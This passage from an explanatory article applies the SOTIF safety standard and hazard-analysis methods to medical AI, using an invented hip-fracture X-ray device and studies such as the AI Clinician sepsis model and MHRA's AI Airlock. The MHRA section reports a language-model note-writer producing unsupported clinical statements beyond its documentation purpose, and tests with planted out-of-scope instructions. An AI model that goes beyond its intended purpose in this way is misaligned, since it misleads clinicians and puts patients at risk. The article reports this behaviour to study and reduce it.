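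| Care setting | Emergency departments with a radiology report within a day | Places with no clinician present | Departments where the report takes several days |
| User | Clinicians trained to read hip X-rays | Patients | Trainees working alone at night |

For each entry in the undecided column, the team collects films or observes users, tests the device, and then moves the entry to the accepted or excluded column. Any entry still undecided at release would be an insufficiency of specification, so a cautious team excludes it until there is evidence.

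Manufacturers differ on which patients their products are for. Of the five products that NICE reviewed, two have no age limit, two are for patients aged two and over, and one is for adults only. NICE warns that such software may not suit children or people with conditions that affect bone health, and it leaves hospitals to make sure that staff use each product within its indications.

### Boundaries that nobody can check

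Hospitals can enforce some of these boundaries automatically. Medical image files normally carry a header with the patient's age and the type of image, so the software could reject a child's film or a CT scan before analysing it, if the header is correct. Detecting a metal implant or a missing part of the hip from the image requires another algorithm, which makes errors of its own. A login can show that the user is a doctor, but not whether the doctor looked at the film before accepting the result.

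Bone disease is harder to exclude because patients can have it for years without knowing. If a doctor has diagnosed it, the hospital record may say so, and staff can follow an instruction not to use the software. In the illustration, 300 of 10,000 patients with fractures have deformed bone, and the software misses half of those patients' fractures. Suppose 100 of the 300 have no diagnosis. Even if staff followed an exclusion for known bone disease, the software would still be used on these 100 patients and would miss about 50 of their fractures. The makers therefore have to treat undiagnosed disease as part of the operating conditions, even if the label excludes bone disease.

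*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same difficulty in cars. Traditional safety engineering could rely on a human operator to keep a system within its limits, such as a pilot who stays on the ground in extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits, and conditions can exceed them without warning, for instance in a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. A trained model may not detect that an input is outside its limits if the relevant feature was missing from its training data. If the training images contained too few people in yellow clothing, a model might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and it would have no basis for flagging the image as unusual. Run-time checks can catch some unfamiliar inputs, but a boundary that depends on them is only as reliable as the checks.

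### Deriving the conditions from data

If experts can't foresee every relevant condition, records of past use might fill the gaps. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive an ODD from such records automatically. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. The method first removes near-duplicates, so that frequent conditions don't get extra weight, and then places a bell-shaped curve around each remaining point. The height of the curve, called the affinity, is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The curves are narrower around isolated records than where records lie close together.

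For a new condition x, the method combines the affinities α₁ to α_N from all N points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby records give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If engineers have records known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential curves until each of those records scores below a set maximum. The engineers decide in advance what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method chooses a threshold using records held back from the construction. Conditions that reach the threshold count as inside the ODD.

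Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recorded conditions, the method recognised only 59% of the conditions in the known ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. It missed the others, which the recorded data did not cover.

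That result points to the main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. The method finds where data are dense, but a condition can be common in the data and still be unsafe. The method therefore keeps unsafe conditions inside the ODD if they appear in the records and excludes valid ones that nobody recorded. In a hospital, it might reveal that the training films include almost no patients over 95, or none who are both very heavy and X-rayed at the bedside. It could not find a gap in the coverage of bone disease unless someone had recorded it as a parameter. If the archive contained many films of diseased bone, the method would place them inside the boundary even if the software missed every fracture in them.

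### Extending the idea to general AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies the ODD to systems with no single purpose, such as large language models. The proposal dates from March 2023 but reached a preprint archive only in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, and draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore proposes that assessors define the intended application first and repeat the assessment for each new one.

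Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations, record each hazard with its trigger and possible effects, and estimate and reduce the risk in the usual way. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier is trained on data that represent some groups poorly. The trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin, and the effect is a greater chance of missing a cancer.

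The categories prompt assessors to consider people that a list of technical conditions would leave out. They don't provide the probabilities, which Khlaaf leaves to future research. They are also too broad to serve as a boundary on their own, since "human health" covers both a hip X-ray and a conversation about diet.

### Whether a specification can be complete enough

All these methods assume that a team can describe the operating conditions well enough before release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises ISO 21448 for making that assumption. The standard allows for gaps in specifications and for the several rounds of experiment developers will need to find them, but according to the paper, it still assumes that developers can close enough gaps to remove unreasonable risk before the first sale. This may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are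 very many of them and each is very rare.

Suppose that 2,000 rare conditions can each make the hip software fail, and that each occurs once in a million films. Together they affect 1 film in 500. A hospital that takes 5,000 hip films a year would see about ten failures a year, but it would meet any particular condition only once in 200 years on average. If the makers found and fixed 100 of the conditions, the failure rate would fall only to about 1 in 526.

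Defenders of ISO 21448 can reply that its activities continue in a loop after release so that the specification can be repaired. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that the standard allows for this improvement, but the risk must already be acceptable when the product first goes on sale. The paper prefers the approach of UL 4600, another safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which allows that a manufacturer's confidence at release may be uncertain and requires measured safety indicators and field feedback to manage this.

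A team can apply ISO 21448 without listing all 2,000 conditions, because it can argue from a sample of real films that failures are rare overall. Sampling helps less with the heavy tail of rare conditions, because repairing them one at a time barely changes the total failure rate. If the sampled failure rate is too high, the makers of the hip software would do better to improve the model's performance on unusual bone in general, or to change what happens after a wrong result, than to keep adding diseases to the specification.

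### Exclusions that are too wide

A manufacturer could also avoid the problem by excluding every difficult patient. Suppose the software misses 500 of 10,000 patients with fractures, and the manufacturer then excludes bone disease, all hip implants and portable images. If these exclusions cover 2,600 of the patients, including 350 of those missed, the software now misses 150 of 7,400, and its published detection rate rises from 95% to 98%. The model hasn't changed, and the 2,600 excluded patients, many of them old and frail, no longer get any help from it.

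Whether an exclusion protects patients depends on how well clinicians perform without the device. Excluding deformed bone is probably right for now, because the software misses half the fractures there. But among the other 2,300 excluded patients, it misses 200 fractures, or about 1 in 12, and its correct warnings might still prevent more misses than its errors cause. The makers should compare clinicians with and without the software in each group before excluding it, and record how many patients each exclusion affects.

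### Devices built on language models

The hip software accepts one kind of image, so its makers can at least name the ways inputs vary. A device built on a large language model may accept anything a patient or doctor says, and ISO/TS 24971-2 does not cover such devices. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined them in its AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and manufacturers test how existing rules work for new products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products studied between April 2025 and March 2026. It acknowledges that current UK guidance on intended purpose is largely written for static devices with clear limits.

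One of the products, TORTUS, transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to write the clinical note. Its intended purpose is documentation, and it excludes diagnosis and treatment decisions. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company describes how it measured "scope drift", its term for output beyond that purpose. Software split each note into short passages and checked them against the transcript and any text the clinician had added. A second language model then assessed whether each unsupported passage would change a diagnosis or prescription, or could plausibly affect clinical decisions in some other way. One such passage was enough to count the whole note as drifting.

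The company tested two safeguards. One looks for unsupported statements in the draft note and removes or revises them. The other screens the clinician's added text for instructions outside the intended purpose, such as a request to include the most likely diagnosis.

| Notes with scope drift | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction screen only | 42% | 30% |
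| Removal of unsupported statements only | 13% | 17% |
| Both safeguards | 10% | 20% |

The screen helped in the simulations, where testers had planted a problematic instruction in every consultation. It had no statistically significant effect in real use, because clinicians rarely wrote such instructions. In SOTIF terms, the company had prepared for a form of direct misuse, but most of the hazardous behaviour arose in ordinary use. MHRA concludes more generally that tests built around deliberate manipulation can miss the variation in routine practice.

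The 39% figure needs careful interpretation, since on average only 2.9% of the passages in a real note drifted. The measure also mixes unsupported text with departures from the device's intended purpose. In the case study's example, a note stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although the consultation contained no evidence for this. The statement could steer a doctor away from the right diagnosis, but it is a documentation error, and the device had not taken on a new function. Conversely, a passage that the transcript supported could never count as drift, even if its presentation influenced the doctor. A language model did the scoring, so the result also includes that model's errors. The figures are good evidence that the device often produced unsupported text of clinical importance, but weaker evidence of how often it left its intended purpose.

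A second product, a health coach from the company Numan, showed that deliberately adding features can also change a product's scope. Numan positions the coach as a wellness tool. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, describes how participants considered what would happen if the coach explained a user's blood tests, remembered past symptoms and tailored its advice to a condition. Each feature seemed low-risk alone, but together they made the product look like a medical device. Participants also regarded advice to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice for most people but possibly as medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

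The participants did not think disclaimers could keep such products within their scope. They wanted technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, and monitoring for use outside the intended purpose. They also saw that strict limits could drive users to general chatbots without them, which is the language-model version of an overly wide exclusion.

SOTIF's inventory of scenarios is of limited use for these devices because no team can list every conversation a device might encounter. Makers can still state who should use the device, for which patients and in what setting. They can also define hazardous behaviour by the output, as TORTUS did with its three questions, and estimate how often it occurs from a sample of real use. The 20% of notes that still drifted with both safeguards on include cases whose triggers nobody had listed in advance. Makers can then follow the rest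 of the SOTIF loop as usual.

Such an estimate applies only to the model and users it was based on. The MHRA reports that models supplied by another company can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. A manufacturer that builds on such a model would have to repeat the sampling regularly, even when its own software has not changed.

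## Identifying hazards and the conditions that trigger them

After writing down the operating conditions, a team can ask how the device might hurt someone when staff use it within those conditions. Clauses 6 and 7 of ISO 21448 cover this work. The team lists the dangerous outputs, then asks what weakness in the device could produce each one and what condition in a real examination would trigger that weakness.

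### From hazardous output to triggering condition

The hip software can give a dangerous result in only a few ways. It can miss a fracture, report one that isn't there, respond too late, or attach its result to the wrong patient or the wrong hip. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* lists similar hazards for a radiotherapy system, including treating the wrong patient and delaying treatment.

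For each dangerous output, analysts look for a possible cause inside the device. A result for the wrong hip could come from a specification that assumes the patient's right side always appears on the left of the image. The triggering condition would be a film that breaks this assumption, perhaps because a radiographer mirrored it by mistake. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem if every test film had the usual orientation.

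A team can also work forwards, from a known condition such as poor positioning to its effects. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, a study of a driverless car, that ISO recommends both directions. Working forwards helps a team judge the triggers it already knows, but hardly helps it find new ones. Working backwards depends on a complete list of dangerous behaviours. For the hazard of coming too close to a pedestrian, Graubohm and colleagues listed two: the car fails to stop, or it steers out of its lane. If they had left out the steering, no later step would have led them to its triggers. Similarly, a hip team that listed only missed fractures would have no reason to look for mirrored films.

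Minor components belong in the analysis too. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examined a hands-free driving function meant to activate only on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, its unintended activation fell into the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis nevertheless found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering.

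Medical software also uses components that screen inputs before they reach the main model. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested the hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which came with helper models to remove films showing metal implants. If a helper missed a single screw, the main model would receive a kind of film that its developers had deliberately left out of the training data.

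### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a good way to build the list of dangerous outputs. Analysts divide a system into nodes and operating steps, as *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes, and use guide words to think of ways each could deviate from what should happen.

For the step "the software returns a result", the word "no" suggests that nothing appears on the screen, and "late" suggests that the result arrives after the patient has gone home. "Reverse" suggests that left and right are swapped, and "other than" suggests that the result belongs to someone else. "Part of" suggests a less obvious case, in which a pelvic film shows both hips but the software analyses only one, and the doctor takes "no fracture" to cover both.

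A HAZOP needs only a description of the intended steps, so a team can start before it has trained a model. It is less useful for explaining why a model fails. "Less accurate than intended" is a valid deviation, but it doesn't indicate which patients are at risk.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each part of a system or step of a process and asks how it could fail, what would follow and how serious the result would be. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports that FMEA is the most common method in radiotherapy, used in 75% of 62 published analyses.

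Teams usually score each failure for occurrence (O), severity (S) and how hard it is to detect (D), then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

RPN = O × S × D

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted FMEA to medical AI, with the audit of Oakden-Rayner's hip model as an example. The auditors scored severity from 1, for a failure that injures nobody and needs no intervention, to 4, for one that could cause injury or death. They scored occurrence from 1, for at most once in six months, to 4, for several times a day. They did not score detection because staff could not easily detect most of the errors in the existing workflow, so nearly every failure would have had the same score.

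On those scales, a potentially fatal failure that happens twice a year (4 × 1 = 4) gets the same score as a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Some radiotherapy teams avoid this problem by treating every failure above a set severity as high-risk, whatever its score. Liu and colleagues stress that the scores rank risks and do not measure safety. Hindmarsh and colleagues add that hospitals should not compare their scores, because scoring methods and local processes differ.

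FMEA works well for analyzing a long technical chain, such as the steps that turn a raw X-ray into the image a model receives. It is weaker when harm comes from a combination of parts that each work as intended.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of that kind. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes its target as unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. The analysts work in four steps:

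1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what directs whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be dangerous if someone omitted it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or continued it for too long or too short a time. The dangerous cases are unsafe control actions.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

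Suppose a hospital uses the hip software's marks to sort the radiologists' reading list, with suspected fractures at the top. The software misses a fracture and the film drops to the bottom. The radiologist reads the list in order and reports the fracture correctly the next morning, but the emergency doctor has already sent the patient home. The sorting works as designed and the radiologist makes no mistake, but the radiologist's reading, which should catch the software's misses, comes latest for the patients whose fractures the software missed. An FMEA of the model alone would probably not reveal this hazard, but an STPA team would find it by asking what happens if the radiologist's report comes too late.

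Safeguards also count as controllers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an output check that suppresses correct answers as one example of an unsafe control action.

Graubohm and colleagues tested how well STPA finds SOTIF triggers. From the single pedestrian hazard they derived 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. Of these, 55 could involve a SOTIF trigger, and the rest, such as those with failed control units, belonged to functional safety. They linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that dazzles the sensors. One trigger could contribute to more than 40 scenarios, and one scenario could have up to 14 triggers, so matching each scenario to a single trigger would have missed most of the connections.

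The number of triggers, 18, depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the weather, since they combined several kinds of rain and snow, which ISO lists separately, into one condition. They also emphasise that STPA doesn't find the hazards it starts from, although other publications imply that it does. It remained unclear whether the method scales to a full system and how anyone could check its thoroughness.

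Comparisons of the three methods have not shown any one to be clearly best. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites a study that applied HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method to an automatic braking system and found advantages and disadvantages in each. In one radiosurgery study in Hindmarsh's review, a team recorded 132 failure modes using FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios using STPA. These counts don't show which method is better, because the items differ in kind and detail. One sensible approach for the hip software would be to use HAZOP for the list of outputs, FMEA for the image-processing chain and STPA for the emergency department.

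### A hazard table for the hip software

Reviewing an existing model's errors can also reveal triggers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their model on 400 hip films and found 10 errors. Its results by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing unusual. A radiologist then reviewed each error and noticed that abnormal bones were common among them. The team searched the test set and found six films with Paget's disease or severe deformity. The model had misread three, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. Six films are too few to estimate the error rate reliably, but they were enough to identify a trigger that the planned subgroup analysis had missed.

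The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find obvious. Heat maps suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the femoral neck, the short length of bone below the ball of the hip. The broken pieces may have lined up there in a smooth curve, as in an intact hip. The researchers caution that little can be concluded from one error.

A third problem appeared when the researchers tested the model on films from Stanford University. It still ranked fractures above healthy hips, but at the original score threshold of 0.62 its detection rate fell from 95.5% to 75%, so it missed 10 of 40 fractures. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to detect more than 95% again. Such shifts may occur because models learn from more than the appearance of bone. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* describes this use of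 other variables, which can differ between hospitals.

The first three rows of this table adapt these findings to the invented device. The other three are invented.

| Trigger | Insufficiency | Hazardous output | Safeguard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture in bone deformed by undiagnosed disease | Too few similar films in training | Missed fracture | Radiologist's report before discharge | Bone shifts; larger operation |
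| Films from a new hospital | Score threshold does not transfer | Many missed fractures | Local test and new threshold before use | Delayed surgery for many patients |
| Broken pieces line up in a smooth curve | Model relies on one edge of the bone | Obvious fracture missed | Doctor reads the film before seeing the result | Delayed surgery |
| Skin fold crosses the femoral neck | Model confuses overlapping lines with a break | False alarm | CT scan before any operation | Unnecessary radiation and hospital stay |
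| Many injured patients arrive at once | No time limit in the specification | Late result | Message telling the doctor not to wait | Delayed treatment |
| Mirrored film | Specification assumes the usual orientation | Result for the wrong hip | Software compares the film's side marker with the request | Broken hip goes untreated |

Several of these safeguards give staff more work. Hindmarsh and colleagues found the same tendency in radiotherapy, where 62% of the studies recommended new or changed procedures and 54% recommended checks, while very few redesigned a process to remove the source of an error. ISO 14971 gives priority to design changes, so the hip team should ask whether the software could make each manual check unnecessary. The safeguard in the last row does this by comparing side markers automatically, although the comparison may fail when a marker is missing.

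### Estimating the risk of one row

A table of words doesn't show which row matters most. For a rough estimate, the team can follow a group of patients along the row and multiply the probability of each step, given that the previous one has happened. For the first row, suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients examined has both a fracture and undiagnosed bone disease. After some retraining, the software misses 40% of these fractures instead of half. Nobody catches 50% of the misses in time, and 20% of the uncaught misses lead to serious harm:

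0.001 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.00004

Among 100,000 patients, 100 meet the triggering condition, the software misses 40 of their fractures, 20 of those misses go uncaught, and 4 patients are seriously harmed. In ISO 14971 terms, if every miss counts as a hazardous situation, P1 is the probability that a patient meets the triggering condition and the software misses the fracture, and P2 is the probability that the miss then goes uncaught and leads to serious harm.

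The formula is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the answer. However, some factors are known less well than others. The next table varies one factor at a time across an illustrative range and holds the others fixed.

| Factor | Estimate | Plausible range | Serious harm per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient meets the triggering condition | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 | 2 to 8 |
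| Software misses the fracture | 40% | 12% to 74% | 1.2 to 7.4 |
| Nobody catches the miss in time | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Uncaught miss causes serious harm | 20% | 10% to 30% | 2 to 6 |

The range for the software's miss rate is roughly what a team could infer from 4 misses in 10 films, and collecting more films would narrow it. The share of misses that nobody catches is the least certain factor, with a ninefold range. It can't be estimated from an image archive because it depends on what doctors do when they see the result. The risk would range from about 0.06 per 100,000 with all four factors at their lowest to about 40 with all at their highest. The factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but reporting only the single figure of 4 would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

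The calculation still helps the team decide what to measure. Suppose the makers had set a limit of 5 per 100,000 for this row. With the other factors at their estimates, the device would exceed the limit if more than 62.5% of misses went uncaught. The team could observe doctors using the software to find out whether the true share is safely below 62.5%.

Each factor has to describe the patients who remain at that step. Doctors might catch 90% of the software's misses in general but only half of those in deformed bone, because such films are hard for people to read too. Using the general figure would lower the estimate from 4 to 0.8, but the actual risk would be unchanged.

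Published rates need the same care. Some hip fractures are invisible on the first X-ray, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Evaluation of Bone Fractures* reports them in 3–10% of negative films. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* reports that CT or MRI later shows a fracture in about 40% of patients with negative or equivocal films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that about a third of patients sent for further imaging have a fracture. The figures differ partly because doctors order more scans when they still suspect a fracture, so a team that took its trigger rate from the wrong group could be wrong by a factor of four or more.

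Even a careful estimate of the failure rate depends on which inputs the device will meet. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe the distribution of these inputs for a complex system. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in use.

### The AI Clinician study

The hip example is invented, but one research group has analyzed the hazards of a medical model and used the results to retrain it. The model, called the AI Clinician, is an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and based the rewards on whether patients in hospital records survived for 90 days.

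In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. Clinical experts defined four hazardous scenarios, two of underdosing and two of overdosing, and the researchers looked for them in 984,269 decision points from an intensive-care database. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

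| Choice defined as unsafe | Patient's condition | Decision points with that condition | Clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
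| Maximum fluid dose | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The study counted 21,489 unsafe choices by clinicians, about 2.2% of all decision points. The rows above add up to 1,000 more than that total, possibly because some choices met two definitions. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe choices. It did better than the clinicians in three scenarios, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

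The researchers then changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a decision matched one of the four scenarios. They found by trial and error that this penalty was large enough to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original model. It recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly because of the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated.

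The study showed that a team can turn a written hazard into a training signal, but its doubtful labels make it harder to judge how much safer the model became. When blood pressure was low, clinicians took the "unsafe" action in 53.7% of cases. Either intensive-care doctors neglect a dangerous condition more than half the time, or the definition of "unsafe" includes many reasonable decisions. The study's analysis gives some support to the second explanation, since doctors were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. The researchers also acknowledge that the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, while some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. A penalty that ignores such reasons could teach a model to overtreat.

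The count of unsafe choices also measures much the same thing that the penalty discouraged, and the researchers counted them on the training data. They did not assess whether patients would have fared better. Even with the penalty, 18,929 unsafe choices remained. Since the four definitions consist of measurable thresholds, a separate rule could have blocked every recommendation that matched them, but it would also have blocked the justified ones.

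The method tests only for hazards that someone has already thought of. Festor and colleagues name several they left out, including giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure. A model could avoid all four tested scenarios and still be dangerous for those patients.

### What later work has added

The AI Clinician study counted the model's recommendations without examining what a doctor would do with them, but more recent studies have extended the analysis to the people who act on a model's choices. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a clinician working with diagnostic software and identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, including over-reliance on the software, unjustified rejection of its advice and misreading of its explanations.

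Hagiwara and colleagues also proposed warning clinicians to look more closely when two explanations of a diagnosis disagree. Their software uses two methods to highlight the parts of an image that explain the diagnosis, then measures how much the highlighted areas overlap, from 0 to 1 for a perfect match. In a test on 40 images of moles and melanomas, the average overlap was 0.13, and the researchers treated anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. A warning set at that level would appear on nearly every image, and clinicians would soon ignore it. The researchers' example of a warning, for an unusual mole, had an overlap of 0.363, well above the average. The hazard analysis is therefore the stronger part of the work, and the signal needs a different threshold and a trial with clinicians.

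Language models may make the analysis quicker. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposes using them within STPA to help engineers identify hazards in systems with machine-learning components. A team developing hip software could ask such a model for diseases that alter the shape of bone and would probably get a longer list than its members would write. The team would still have to check which of those diseases make the software fail, and a language model trained on published cases may omit the same rare conditions as the experts.

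## Searching for unsafe scenarios that nobody has foreseen

A hazard analysis can only list triggers that someone on the team has seen or can imagine. ISO 21448 covers the rest in clause 11, on evaluating unknown scenarios, and in Annex C, which gives non-binding guidance on verification and validation. Developers explore the system's possible inputs to try to find unknown scenarios, then estimate the risk from those they haven't found.

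Finding unsafe scenarios and estimating how often failures occur need different tests. If engineers pick 1,000 awkward scenarios and the car behaves dangerously in 50, they have found 50 problems, but they can't conclude that it fails on 5% of journeys. A random sample of ordinary driving does give a rate, but most of it is uneventful, so finding rare failures takes a long time.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe area. These inputs are a useful place to look, but being outside the training distribution is not the same as being unsafe. A model may give the right result for a film from a new X-ray detector that is unlike anything in the training data, and it can fail on a kind of patient that the training data included.

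### How car makers search

ISO names long-term vehicle testing as one validation measure. A fleet drives ordinary routes for months, and engineers investigate every hard brake and every driver takeover. If the routes are typical, engineers can also use the trial to estimate the failure rate. However, a 100,000 km trial will probably miss a condition that occurs once in a million km.

Simulation is faster. Engineers describe a scenario by parameters, such as a pedestrian's walking speed and the height of the sun, and a computer draws random values and runs thousands of versions. In a search-based simulation, the program uses the result of each run to choose the next one. For example, it might keep moving the pedestrian's starting point to shrink the gap to the car until the two collide. Both methods can vary only what the engineers put in, so if the simulated world has no polished tanker lorries,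 no run will reveal that the car brakes for its own reflection in one.

Engineers use combinatorial testing to find conditions that are dangerous only in combination. If they consider three values each for weather, light, road shape and traffic, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values. These tests include only 9 of the 27 combinations of any three conditions, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when fog, dusk and a bend are all present. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method that adds sampling of parameter values to combinatorial testing but still depends on experts' knowledge.

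Cars already on the road provide a fourth source of unforeseen scenarios, and ISO lists field monitoring of SOTIF incidents among the measures for the operation phase. Customers encounter conditions that no test planner considered, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

A strange incident becomes a known scenario once engineers can say what caused it. They rebuild the recording in a simulator and change one element at a time. Suppose a car braked unexpectedly near a parked van when the sun was low. If the simulated car still brakes without the van but no longer brakes without the low sun, the sun is part of the triggering condition. Until engineers establish such a link, ISO calls the suspected cause a "potential triggering condition".

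### Why medicine has no equivalent simulator

Much of this work relies on a simulator, which has the exact position of every pedestrian because the program placed them there. ISO notes that a complete and true description of a scene is possible only in simulation, because real sensors and drivers perceive an incomplete and possibly wrong version of it. The simulator also reacts to what the car does, so when the car brakes, the car behind it brakes too.

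An equivalent for the hip software would have to generate a patient with a plausible skeleton and medical history, then the X-ray, the doctor's response and the patient's recovery. Software can simulate the physics of an X-ray beam, but the biology is much harder to simulate. Nobody has a general formula for how Paget's disease reshapes a particular thigh bone, or how a crack runs through it, whereas an engineer can measure a lorry. A model could learn these shapes from X-rays, but rarer diseases provide fewer X-rays to learn from.

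Finding out the correct diagnosis for real patients also takes time, whereas a car's mistake often becomes obvious within seconds. To establish which patients in their main validation set had a fracture, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues combined X-ray reports, CT or MRI scans of 96 patients, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgery confirmed 585 of the 640 fractures. In routine care, a patient whose fracture everyone missed may go to a different hospital or never come back, and the first hospital's record will still show "no fracture". Liu and colleagues warn that hospitals often don't collect the true diagnosis for each case once a system is live, so auditors have to rely on weaker evidence, such as adverse-event registers and user complaints.

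In some specialties, even experts disagree about the correct answer. Depending on the task, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or the patient's later outcome as the reference.

Medical developers therefore have to replace the simulator with several partial methods:

| Method in driving | Nearest medical counterpart |
|---|---|
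| Long road trials | Tests at new hospitals; silent running on live patients |
| Investigation of each incident | Expert review of every error |
| Analysis of fleet recordings | Algorithms that group cases into hidden subgroups |
| Combinatorial tests | Controlled corruption of images, singly and in combination |
| Simulation | Synthetic rare cases |

### Testing at new hospitals

An X-ray contains information about the hospital as well as the patient. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* trained models on 17,587 X-rays and found that they could predict 5 patient traits and 14 features of the hospital process from the image alone. The models identified the scanner model perfectly. A fracture detector can exploit such clues if, for example, most patients with fractures are X-rayed on the emergency department's scanner. The clues remain predictive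 at the original hospital, so only X-rays from elsewhere can expose the problem.

Whether a test at a new hospital reveals a problem depends on the measure used. The detection rate of Oakden-Rayner's hip model fell by a fifth on films from Stanford, but its area under the curve (AUC) hardly changed. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random film with a fracture a higher score than a random film without one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was 0.994 in Adelaide and 0.980 at Stanford, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team that compared only AUCs would have passed a model that, in the researchers' view, was clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold. The test therefore has to measure the detection rate with the threshold kept fixed.

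Models often transfer poorly between hospitals. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that only three of seven models for childhood pneumonia performed acceptably across sites.

Testing at a new hospital is a good way to find problems that affect many of its films, such as an unfamiliar scanner or a threshold that doesn't transfer. It is less useful for rare diseases. The Stanford set contained 81 films, too few to expect more than a handful with any unusual condition. The researchers had also removed films with metal implants, so the test could not show what would happen if such a film reached the model.

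### Reviewing every error

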